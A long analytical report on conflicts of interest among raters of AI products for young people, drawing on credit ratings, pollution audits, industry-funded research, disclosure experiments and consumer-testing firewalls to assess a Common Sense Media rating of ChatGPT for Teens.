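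The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants were the most likely to be penalized if reports were accurate. When the regulator's own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

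Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one achieved. The bonus probably helped, since the pollution auditors reported at these plants jumped when it began. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. The researchers also argue that the reforms depended on each other. Without re-checks, for instance, a plant could have bribed a well-paid auditor. A rater that copies only one of the four reforms should not expect anything like an 80% improvement.

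These results look more hopeful than those of Moore and colleagues, whose negotiating agents gave partisan valuations even when they were paid to be accurate. The difference may be that many Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers, which people can stop doing when they have a reason to, while the agents seem to have believed their own valuations. An AI rating involves both reporting facts and making judgments. Outsiders can check whether an alert reached a parent, much as the colleges checked a chimney, but they can't measure whether a missing alert counts as a "severe" harm.

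### What carries over to AI raters

AI raters seldom charge a company for each rating, so they have a weaker temptation to inflate ratings than the agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model. The Youth AI Safety Institute's grants from industry don't depend on a particular result, which makes them more like payment in advance. But a rater that wants another grant has some of the same worries as a credit rating agency with a large customer. Apollo Research charges AI companies for its evaluations, which is closer to the issuer-pays arrangement, though its fees don't depend on the outcome.

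Ties other than fees can also affect ratings. Between 2001 and 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. The OpenAI Foundation is in a partly similar position because it funds the Institute and holds a large stake in OpenAI. But it does not own the Institute, so it has less power over the Institute than a large shareholder has over a company.

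The CDO evidence is hard to apply to co-development because the rating agencies both advised banks and earned fees from them, and Griffin and Tang's data can't separate the two influences. Their results show how far ratings can drift when a rater does both, but they don't isolate the effect of advice, which matters most for a nonprofit that advises an AI company for free.

Companies can't easily shop for favorable ratings of consumer chatbots, because Common Sense Media tests those without permission and publishes bad results. Shopping is a greater danger with unreleased models, because the company decides which evaluators get access. It can choose a more lenient evaluator next time, and readers may never learn that a stricter one was available. Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would take that choice away from the company.

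Reputation probably restrains AI raters less than it restrains credit-rating agencies. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the rater lied, and they admit that this assumption is somewhat extreme even in finance. Defaults are public, but a teenager's harmful conversation with an AI may never be seen by anyone else. If it comes to light, people are more likely to blame the AI company than the rater that approved the product.

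Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Common Sense Media has no similar power over ChatGPT, so its ratings will make products safer only if parents, schools, lawmakers or the companies act on them.

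## Does company funding change what researchers find?

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products, while governments and charities pay for others. Researchers can compare the two groups to see whether funding affects the results, much as economists compared S&P's ratings before and after it began charging issuers. Researchers have published hundreds of these trial comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

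### Drug and device trials

In 2017, Lundh and colleagues combined the best of these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence. They included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, but the reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about harms, which is too few to show whether funding affected them.

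Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or reported the outcomes they had planned to measure. Company-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Checking every study for the standard flaws would therefore not have revealed the reason for the gap.

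Company-funded drug trials could have better results even if everyone involved is scrupulous, because companies may mostly pay for trials that are likely to succeed. By the time a company pays for a large trial, it has usually tested the drug on animals and small groups of patients, and has dropped other drugs that did badly. A university may test an old or doubtful drug because nobody knows whether it works.

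This could account for much of the gap in results, and the Cochrane figures can't rule it out. The review also found that the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. The same explanation fits that finding less well, because researchers have less need to overstate the case when a drug works well. But the finding comes from only six papers.

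More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials that companies funded at least partly. The results favoured the company's product in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and in about 80% of those with mixed funding. The rate may be lower with mixed funding because the other funders restrained the company, or because companies share the cost of their less promising drugs.

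### Reviews of passive smoking

The evidence on passive smoking is harder to explain away, because authors who review existing research don't choose which product to test. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 to see whether their conclusions depended on the quality of the review, the authors' affiliations or something else. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

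That figure compares odds, not probabilities, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If one in ten independent reviews found no harm, the odds would be 1 to 9. Odds 88 times as high would mean that about nine in ten industry-linked reviews found no harm. That difference is still far larger than any in the drug trials.

Very few of the reviews were systematic, so most authors had a lot of freedom in deciding which studies to discuss and how much weight to give them. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them. (How readers respond when they do see a funding statement is a separate question.)

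The tobacco companies may have found authors who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. In that case the money didn't change anyone's mind, but it probably helped those authors publish more. A doctor who read a few reviews would have thought the experts were more divided than they were.

### How sound studies can add up to a slanted literature

A researcher can favour a product by choosing what to compare it with or how long to test it. A new painkiller will look good next to a low dose of a competitor, and it will look safe in a two-week trial if its side effects take a year to appear. Both trials could be accurate and well run. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that social media experiments have a similar weakness. In most of them, people take a short break from a platform, but harms such as depression or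 extremism might build up over years and would not disappear in a few weeks.

The choice of outcome also affects what researchers find. Twitter, now called X, tested whether notes written by users could slow the spread of false posts. The study found a meaningful drop in engagement with a post after a note appeared, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the researchers would have reached a very different conclusion if they had measured all sharing, before and after the note.

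Researchers also decide how strong a result must be before they call it real. A common standard is a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. In internal research on whether Facebook improved well-being, Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted p-values below 0.1. A joint study by Meta and academics found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of effects tested, the p-value rose to 0.076. The researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have met the standard Meta used for benefits. The correction was good practice, and the looser standard came from a different study, but a reader of both would get a lopsided picture of Facebook's effects.

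Company funding can also affect which results are published. Facebook's researchers reported that hate speech fell substantially after one of the company's interventions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study the company has published about an intervention that failed, though some presumably have. Publishing only favorable results resembles ratings shopping, in which bond issuers seek ratings from several agencies and use the most favorable.

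A company can also influence findings without interfering in the research, by funding researchers whose methods already favor its products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Drug companies once funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and the money helped those researchers become prominent. An AI company could do the same by funding a rater whose existing criteria suit its products. That rater could then hire more staff and publish more ratings than a stricter one, while keeping full editorial independence.

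Companies can also pay for good research that focuses on other people's responsibility for a problem. Coca-Cola funded work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise, and social media companies have supported many studies of how to discourage users from sharing false news. Common Sense Media's guides and courses with OpenAI raise a similar concern. Teaching people to use ChatGPT more safely is worthwhile, but it doesn't test whether the product is safe for people who haven't taken a course.

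### Meta's election study

In joint research the company helps do the work, which makes it closer than a grant to what Common Sense Media did with OpenAI. The best-documented example is a study of the 2020 American election by Meta, then called Facebook, and 17 outside academics.

Facebook (2020) published the rules in advance. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose the other 15 members. Facebook covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. Both sides would record their hypotheses and planned analyses before starting each study (pre-registration), so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. Facebook could review papers and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not block publication. It invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and report on it.

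On paper, these terms were better than METR's for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary. But at least seven of the 17 academics, including both leaders, have disclosed research grants from Meta at some point.

The experiments changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. One showed users the newest posts first instead of those chosen by the company's algorithm. Another removed reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The first four papers came out in July 2023. The changes greatly affected what people saw, but Andrew Guess, one of the academics, reported only "limited evidence" of any effect on their political attitudes and behaviour.

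Wagner spent more than 500 hours in meetings of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership and conducted 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, a conversation with Hendrix (2023), Wagner stood by a published verdict that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others. The academics had only "independence by permission".

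The academics had the final say on the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. But Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test. They also never held the raw data on individual users. Academics usually get such data by becoming temporary employees of the company, but this team declined, to avoid any financial tie. Meta's staff handled the data instead, sometimes sharing a screen while the academics watched, so refusing the company's money made the team more dependent on its employees. An institute with an independent board might have solved the problem of pay, but it would have needed its own access to the data to remove that dependence.

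Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one episode that fits this description, a team on the project asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After the journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

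Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those papers before the others. Wagner pointed out in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that a suspicious reader could see this as a way to draw wide attention to the news that Facebook needed no new regulations. But the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* quotes Wagner's conclusion that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

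The academics did resist Meta over publicity, where they had the most control. They hired their own publicists and refused to meet Meta's. When Meta wanted to release a statement by its policy chief, Nick Clegg, before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected and the company waited. Clegg then said the papers added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Wagner and the journal *Science* thought his statement went too far.

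### The algorithm that changed during the experiment

A more serious problem emerged later. The experiment compared the newest-first feed with Facebook's ordinary feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During those months, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper did not report them.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to estimate how much Facebook's emergency changes mattered. The original paper had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the newest-first feed. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Combining the two figures suggests that, without the emergency changes,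 the ordinary feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods they studied only partly overlap. Even so, readers who took the original paper as a description of Facebook's normal algorithm probably thought too well of the algorithm.

*Science* published the criticism with an editorial warning that the measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

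There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to improve the study's results. The aftermath of a bitterly disputed election gave it another obvious reason to make them. But pre-registration could not have prevented the problem, because it commits researchers to a plan without stopping the company from changing the product. AI raters face the same risk. The Youth AI Safety Institute knew the launch date of ChatGPT for Teens, but it had no sure way of knowing about smaller changes during its tests.

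The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), have since defended it against broader criticism in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over data, but strongly rejected claims in another article that such research had let companies control how variables were coded and was part of a long-term effort to absolve the platforms of blame.

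*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answered that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers, and that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because the academics may have made every scientific decision themselves, which Wagner's account largely supports, and still have lacked a fact about the product that they needed to interpret their results.

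### How common are industry ties?

Three recent studies have counted researchers' ties to technology companies. Their figures differ widely, partly because the studies cover different fields and count different things.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, in which at least one author listed a company affiliation. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation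 Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted papers at ten leading AI conferences that thanked a company for funding.

| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media | Recent job, funding or collaboration, found in public records | 49% |
| The same | The same | Any tie that a reader could find in the article itself | 20% |
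| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing, 2000–2024 | An author's company affiliation | 28% (over a third in 2024) |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Those at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding in the acknowledgements | 10% |

Both studies miss some ties to companies. Bosten and Kleinberg's would not count a professor with a Google grant, and Gnewuch and Ruas's would not count a Google employee whose paper thanked no funder. Gnewuch and Ruas's data also end in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to AI research now.

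The 49% figure uses a broad definition. Collaboration was the most common tie, and one author out of many was enough to count the whole article, although only 21% of the individual authors had a tie. But public records also miss a great deal. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited these articles, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. (Two of the study's four authors belong to a research centre that has received money from Microsoft, which they disclose.)

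Industry ties were concentrated among prominent researchers. Almost every researcher who wrote six or more of these articles had ties, as did about a third of the academic editors. A rater that wants well-known advisers without industry ties may have few to choose from, at least in social media research.

None of these counts shows that a tie changed a finding. The nearest evidence is about which topics researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found unusually many ties in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually few in research on how platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users' behaviour, or funded people who were already studying it. Research on mental health had about the average share of ties, so there is no sign that companies avoided that subject. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not examine whether the tied articles on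 mental health reached milder conclusions.

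## Does disclosing a conflict protect the people who rely on a rating?

Regulators and professional bodies often try disclosure before anything stricter, partly because it lets a rater keep its ties to the companies it rates. Disclosure could let readers discount what a conflicted rater tells them, discourage raters from accepting ties they would be embarrassed to announce, and help journalists and researchers decide which ratings to check more closely.

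Whether disclosure protects people depends on when it happens. Mathematicians had already written problems for a test when Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it, and child-safety groups joined a California coalition before learning that OpenAI funded it.

### Coin jars and house prices

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on whether people discount conflicted advice correctly. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The 147 student participants were either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned up to $5 for accuracy, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value for an estimator to read.

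Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of those groups, a note in large bold type under the advice explained this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
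| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the conflicted advisers exaggerate more, raising their suggestions by $4. The gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50, which could be chance. Estimators therefore made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, while the advisers earned about a quarter more. (The evidence for the larger errors is strong, but both changes in earnings narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance.)

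Guesses after disclosure were almost exactly right on average, but they were too scattered to count as a success. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers knew what comparable homes had sold for, worked with the same estimator throughout and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but they still earned less when they knew about the conflict.

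Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons disclosure might make advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. The evidence for exaggeration was mixed, since some advisers toned down their advice for fear of being ignored. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, because people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

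Disclosure has backfired in some laboratory experiments but not all. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. A children's charity that has grown used to a partner's way of thinking is not lying, so its readers have little idea how much to discount its ratings.

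Even a precise warning may not protect people from a biased suggestion. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the American population, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read only that the person "may have been trying" to push them one way or another. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

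### Following advice that one distrusts

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much as roll B, and about 92% of people preferred it in earlier tests. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the other person picked B. When these advisers recommended B, 52% of people followed the advice without disclosure of the conflict, and 81% followed it with disclosure.

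People who read the disclosure trusted the advice less, but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it. Rejecting it would have implied that the adviser was corrupt, or would have openly denied the adviser a prize. The effect shrank when people chose in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

Parents usually read a rating at home and owe the rater nothing, so they probably feel little of this pressure. A school that takes free training from a rater, or a small charity that works with the rater on legislation, may feel more. Both would do better to learn about the rater's ties to AI labs from a third party.

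Loewenstein and colleagues also report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they saw it beside unconflicted advice. But the comparison seemed to help only when both pieces of advice arrived together, people knew which adviser had the conflict, and the bias was obvious. A parent who reads Common Sense Media's rating in October and an unconnected group's report the following spring gets much less help from the comparison.

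### Doctors and funding labels

Some readers react strongly to a disclosure. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied how rigorous each trial was and randomly assigned whether its summary named a drug company as the funder, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell strong trials from weak ones, but their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as when it named the government. Disclosing company funding lowered their trust in rigorous trials as well as poor ones.

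The doctors had some reason to be wary of company-funded trials. The Cochrane review found that these trials had more favourable results even though they did about as well on the standard quality checks, so a funding label may give readers information that the methods section does not. But the doctors also rated trials as less rigorous when they saw a company's name, which was a mistake.

A parent who learns only that "industry" funds an AI rater could make the same mistake, discounting the rater's criticism of a partner as much as its praise. The criticism is usually more trustworthy, so the parent could dismiss a sound warning about a dangerous product.

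### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

Unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, raters can usually decline an incentive such as a grant or a partnership. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that disclosure has a different effect when advisers have that choice.

The advisers in the experiment saw a grid of 900 dots, knew how many were filled, and advised someone who could see only nine of the dots. When advisers had no choice about the conflict of interest, disclosing it again made their advice worse. Their advice was too high by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without.

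In the next experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% of those who knew they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Disclosure had no significant effect on the advice of those who accepted the conflict, so the improvement came mainly from the advisers who refused it. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons.

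Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as mandatory disclosure in a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers. About 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when nobody would know, 24% when they could choose whether to reveal it and 16% when they had to. But the experimenters told people when an adviser had chosen to reveal nothing. Readers of an AI rating get no such notice, and may take silence to mean that no tie exists.

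There is also some evidence of deterrence outside the laboratory. Sah and Loewenstein note that after Washington, DC, made drug companies disclose their marketing spending in the city, including gifts to doctors, that spending trended downwards, though other causes could have contributed.

This is the most encouraging evidence for making raters disclose their ties, but it applies less well to partnerships that both sides want to publicize. Common Sense Media announced its work with OpenAI onstage, as something that would help families. It might still hesitate if it had to mention that work on every rating of ChatGPT or publish the size of a grant.

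### The American rules on endorsements

The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, last substantially revised in 2023, explain how American law on deceptive advertising applies to endorsements. An advertisement must clearly disclose any connection between the endorser and the seller that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Such a "material connection" could be a payment, a free product, a family relationship or a business partnership.

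The Guides also cover endorsements by organisations, because people tend to think that a group's judgement is less subjective than one person's. An organisation must reach its endorsement through a process that fairly reflects its collective view. If the advertisement presents the organisation as an expert body, the organisation must use suitable experts or standards to evaluate the product. The American Medical Association's seal on untested Sunbeam appliances would have failed that requirement.

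OpenAI's announcement included Robbie Torney's praise for the parental controls, which could well count as an endorsement. The announcement disclosed at least part of the connection by crediting Common Sense Media's help. The Guides could also apply if a company quoted a favourable rating in an advertisement or a shop displayed one beside a product.

The Guides apply much less to a rating on the rater's own website, because they define an endorsement as a promotional message, and a rating that a nonprofit publishes independently is normally not one. A harsh rating doesn't endorse anything. The commission's main law also covers only organisations that operate for their own or their members' profit. This excludes most charities, although the commission can still pursue a company that misuses a charity's name. The Guides are not binding rules, so the commission has to prove in each case that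 an advertisement was deceptive.

For an ordinary rating, then, the amount of disclosure is largely up to the rater.

### What the ChatGPT for Teens rating discloses

The summary of the October 2026 rating ends with a statement that the Youth AI Safety Institute gets money from philanthropy and industry, including "the makers of some of the technologies we evaluate", and that it has full editorial independence. The same wording appears in the Institute's description of its methods.

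The statement is true and easy to find, but neither it nor the full web text of the assessment shows whether OpenAI is one of those makers. To learn more, a reader has to visit the Institute's home page, which lists the OpenAI Foundation as a funder.

The joint work is harder to find. The assessment says that ChatGPT for Teens built on the parental controls from September 2025, but not that Common Sense Media advised OpenAI on them. It also leaves out the teachers' course and the ballot measure. The home page doesn't mention any of this either. The claim of editorial independence doesn't replace disclosure of the joint work, because it is about interference by funders, not about Common Sense Media reviewing its own work.

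The Institute has been more specific elsewhere. When the journalist Geoffrey Fowler joined it in May, he named Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation as funders and said they "get no say over what we publish". Because Fowler had named the funders, the technology blogger Gruber (2026) could object to the arrangement. He quoted Fowler's assurance and was still sceptical of "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors".

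Many people learned of the October rating from news coverage, which did not always include the funding statement. Marketplace's written introduction to its interview called the rating "an independent evaluation" and did not mention funding. Fried's article for Axios didn't mention funding either. The Associated Press story on ABC News reported in its last sentence that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. That is more specific than the rating's own disclosure, although the listed funder is the OpenAI Foundation, not the company. None of the three mentioned the advice on parental controls.

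### A more specific disclosure

A better statement would name the company, give the amount and identify any joint work that bears on the product. For this rating, it could read as follows, with the Institute filling in the brackets:

> The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave the Institute [amount] in [year], or [share] of our budget. Our parent organisation, Common Sense Media, has worked with OpenAI since January 2024, including on a course for teachers. It advised OpenAI on its September 2025 parental controls, which we test here. Robbie Torney, who leads our evaluations, publicly called those controls "a good starting point". In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a California ballot measure, which they later halted. [Names] worked on both the partnership and this rating. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct facts but not change our conclusions.

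A parent might not read all of that, and the experiments give little reason to think that parents who did would discount the rating by the right amount. The disclosures would be more useful to researchers and reporters, who could check whether the Institute was gentler on features that Common Sense Media had advised on, or ask why the same person worked on both sides. Publishing amounts would also let them see whether the Institute was coming to depend on one company.

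Moral licensing remains a risk, since staff who have written such a frank statement might feel they have done enough about the conflict. The details in the statement would at least make it easier for outsiders to notice if the staff became careless.

Parents need a shorter disclosure next to the rating, such as "OpenAI's affiliated foundation helps fund us, and our parent organisation advised OpenAI on features we tested." The Institute could put the same sentence near the top of its press release, where a hurried reporter would see it.

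## Which firewalls keep building and rating apart?

Disclosure leaves readers to work out how much to discount a conflicted rating. A firewall is a rule meant to reduce the conflict itself by keeping the people, money or decisions of partnership work away from rating work. Consumer testing organisations have used such rules for decades, mostly to guard against the influence of advertisers and free samples. They have less experience with testers who helped design the product.

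### Nine safeguards

The table matches the main safeguards to the accountants' five threats.

| Safeguard | How it works | Threats it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | People who advise a company never rate its products | Self-review, familiarity, advocacy |
| Recusal | A person with a tie withdraws from a particular rating | Self-interest, self-review, familiarity |
| Waiting period | Someone who worked with a company waits before rating it | Self-review, familiarity |
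| Gift limit | No company supplies more than a set share of income | Self-interest |
| Multi-year gift that the donor can't withdraw | A bad rating costs the rater nothing until the gift runs out | Self-interest, intimidation |
| Anonymous purchase | Testers get the product as ordinary customers do | Self-interest, intimidation |
| Published methods | Outsiders can see the tests and pass marks | All five, but only by making bias easier to spot |
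| Outside re-scoring | People with no tie score the same evidence again | Self-review, familiarity, advocacy |
| No company veto | The company may correct facts but can't block or edit the rating | Intimidation |

Having separate staff build and rate products only partly solves the problem of self-review. The chief executive who announced a partnership may also set the testers' budget. Colleagues can also share a bias. In one experiment, employees who had no part in a hiring decision still favoured the person their manager had picked.

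A fixed waiting period works badly because it can end while the product still contains the feature a rater advised on. Suppose Common Sense Media had imposed a one-year ban on rating ChatGPT for anyone who advised on OpenAI's September 2025 parental controls. The ban would have ended about when the Youth AI Safety Institute finished testing ChatGPT for Teens, which still included those controls. It would be better to bar advisers from rating a feature for as long as the product contains it.

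A rater needs to limit both what each company gives and what the industry gives in total. If the Institute capped each company's gifts at 5% of its $20 million budget, or $1 million a year, ten companies could still supply half the budget. Long gifts with staggered end dates also reduce how much money comes up for renewal at once. If a rater has five equal five-year gifts, each ending in a different year, only a fifth of that money is up for renewal in any one year.

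Outside re-scoring is probably the best protection against self-review, because it doesn't require the rater's staff to forget what they recommended. It need not take long. The Institute's main test of crisis resources used 201 prompts, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. With one response per prompt, a clinician who spent two minutes on each response could re-score both sets in about 13 hours. Re-scoring can't correct a poor choice of prompts, though, so someone independent should also help write the test.

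### How consumer testers buy products

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that began testing products in 1936, sends staff and anonymous "secret shoppers" to buy products from ordinary shops. They pay full retail price, and the organisation accepts no samples, according to its *Research & Testing*. A manufacturer therefore can't send a specially chosen washing machine, or delay a test by refusing to supply one. Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million in a year to test, rate and review over 10,000 products and services.

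Which?, its British counterpart, also buys what it tests. Its researchers talk to companies about upcoming products, but Which?'s *Our statement of editorial independence* says they do so only for editorial reasons and that no company can influence what they choose to test.

Stiftung Warentest, which the German parliament set up in 1964, adds a further step. After buying products anonymously, it sends them to outside laboratories that follow its specifications, as Stiftung Warentest explains. It uses about 200 laboratories, and a test can cost up to €50,000, according to Monocle. The people who measure a product's performance are therefore not the people who publish the verdict. (A commercial laboratory may have manufacturers among its other customers, so this arrangement can bring in conflicts of its own.)

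An AI rater can cheaply copy a secret shopper's anonymous purchases by opening ordinary accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute does. But a company can change a chatbot overnight, unlike a washing machine that a shopper has already taken away. The institute also formally asks the company for information before testing, which warns it that a test is coming. The institute could run some of its prompts before sending that request and repeat them later. If the answers improved suddenly, readers would at least know when the change happened.

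### Selling the right to advertise a good rating

Consumer Reports takes no advertising and for decades did not let companies mention its ratings in their advertisements. It began to relax the ban in about 2016, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024). At first, brands could pay to reproduce whole articles, including criticism of their products and praise for competitors, on their websites. Since a pilot in 2020, they have also been able to pay to use a "CR Recommended" mark in advertisements.

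A company can buy Consumer Reports' mark only after the rating is out, and Consumer Reports (2021) says it will revoke a recommendation if a product becomes unsafe or underperforms. Advertisements must carry a code that links to a list of the product's "highs" and "lows". Brands can't quote only a flattering phrase, and Consumer Reports' *No Commercial Use Policy* forbids excerpts that lose context. An executive at the appliance maker LG told Retail Brew that having to show the faults made the deal "definitely a harder sell for leadership", but LG bought the mark. More than half of participating brands have renewed each year.

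These rules protect buyers better than the charity logos of the 1990s did, because the mark is based on a test and shoppers can find the criticism. They don't remove the self-interest threat. Consumer Reports can sell the mark only for products it recommends, so recommending more products could earn it more money. The credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive. But Consumer Reports also publishes its bad ratings, and most of its money for testing comes from members and donors, who don't benefit much from inflated ratings.

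Consumer Reports would not reveal the size of its licence fees. For the 2020 pilot, YGS, the company that sells the licences, listed a price of $7,500 per model for six months' use on a manufacturer's own website and unpaid social media. LG's website featured 29 recommended appliances in 2024. If LG paid the pilot price for all of them, it would owe $435,000 a year, about 1.5% of what Consumer Reports spends on testing. Use in advertising and shop displays could cost more, and other brands also pay fees.

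Consumer Reports' *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness* says the organisation is "funded entirely by members and donors, not advertisers or corporations". Licence fees from LG are hard to reconcile with that claim. Consumer Reports also sells manufacturers subscriptions to its data to help improve products before they reach the market. This is a mild form of co-development, since it may later test a product its research helped shape. But because it offers the data to manufacturers generally, it is less likely to become attached to one company's success than if it gave private advice.

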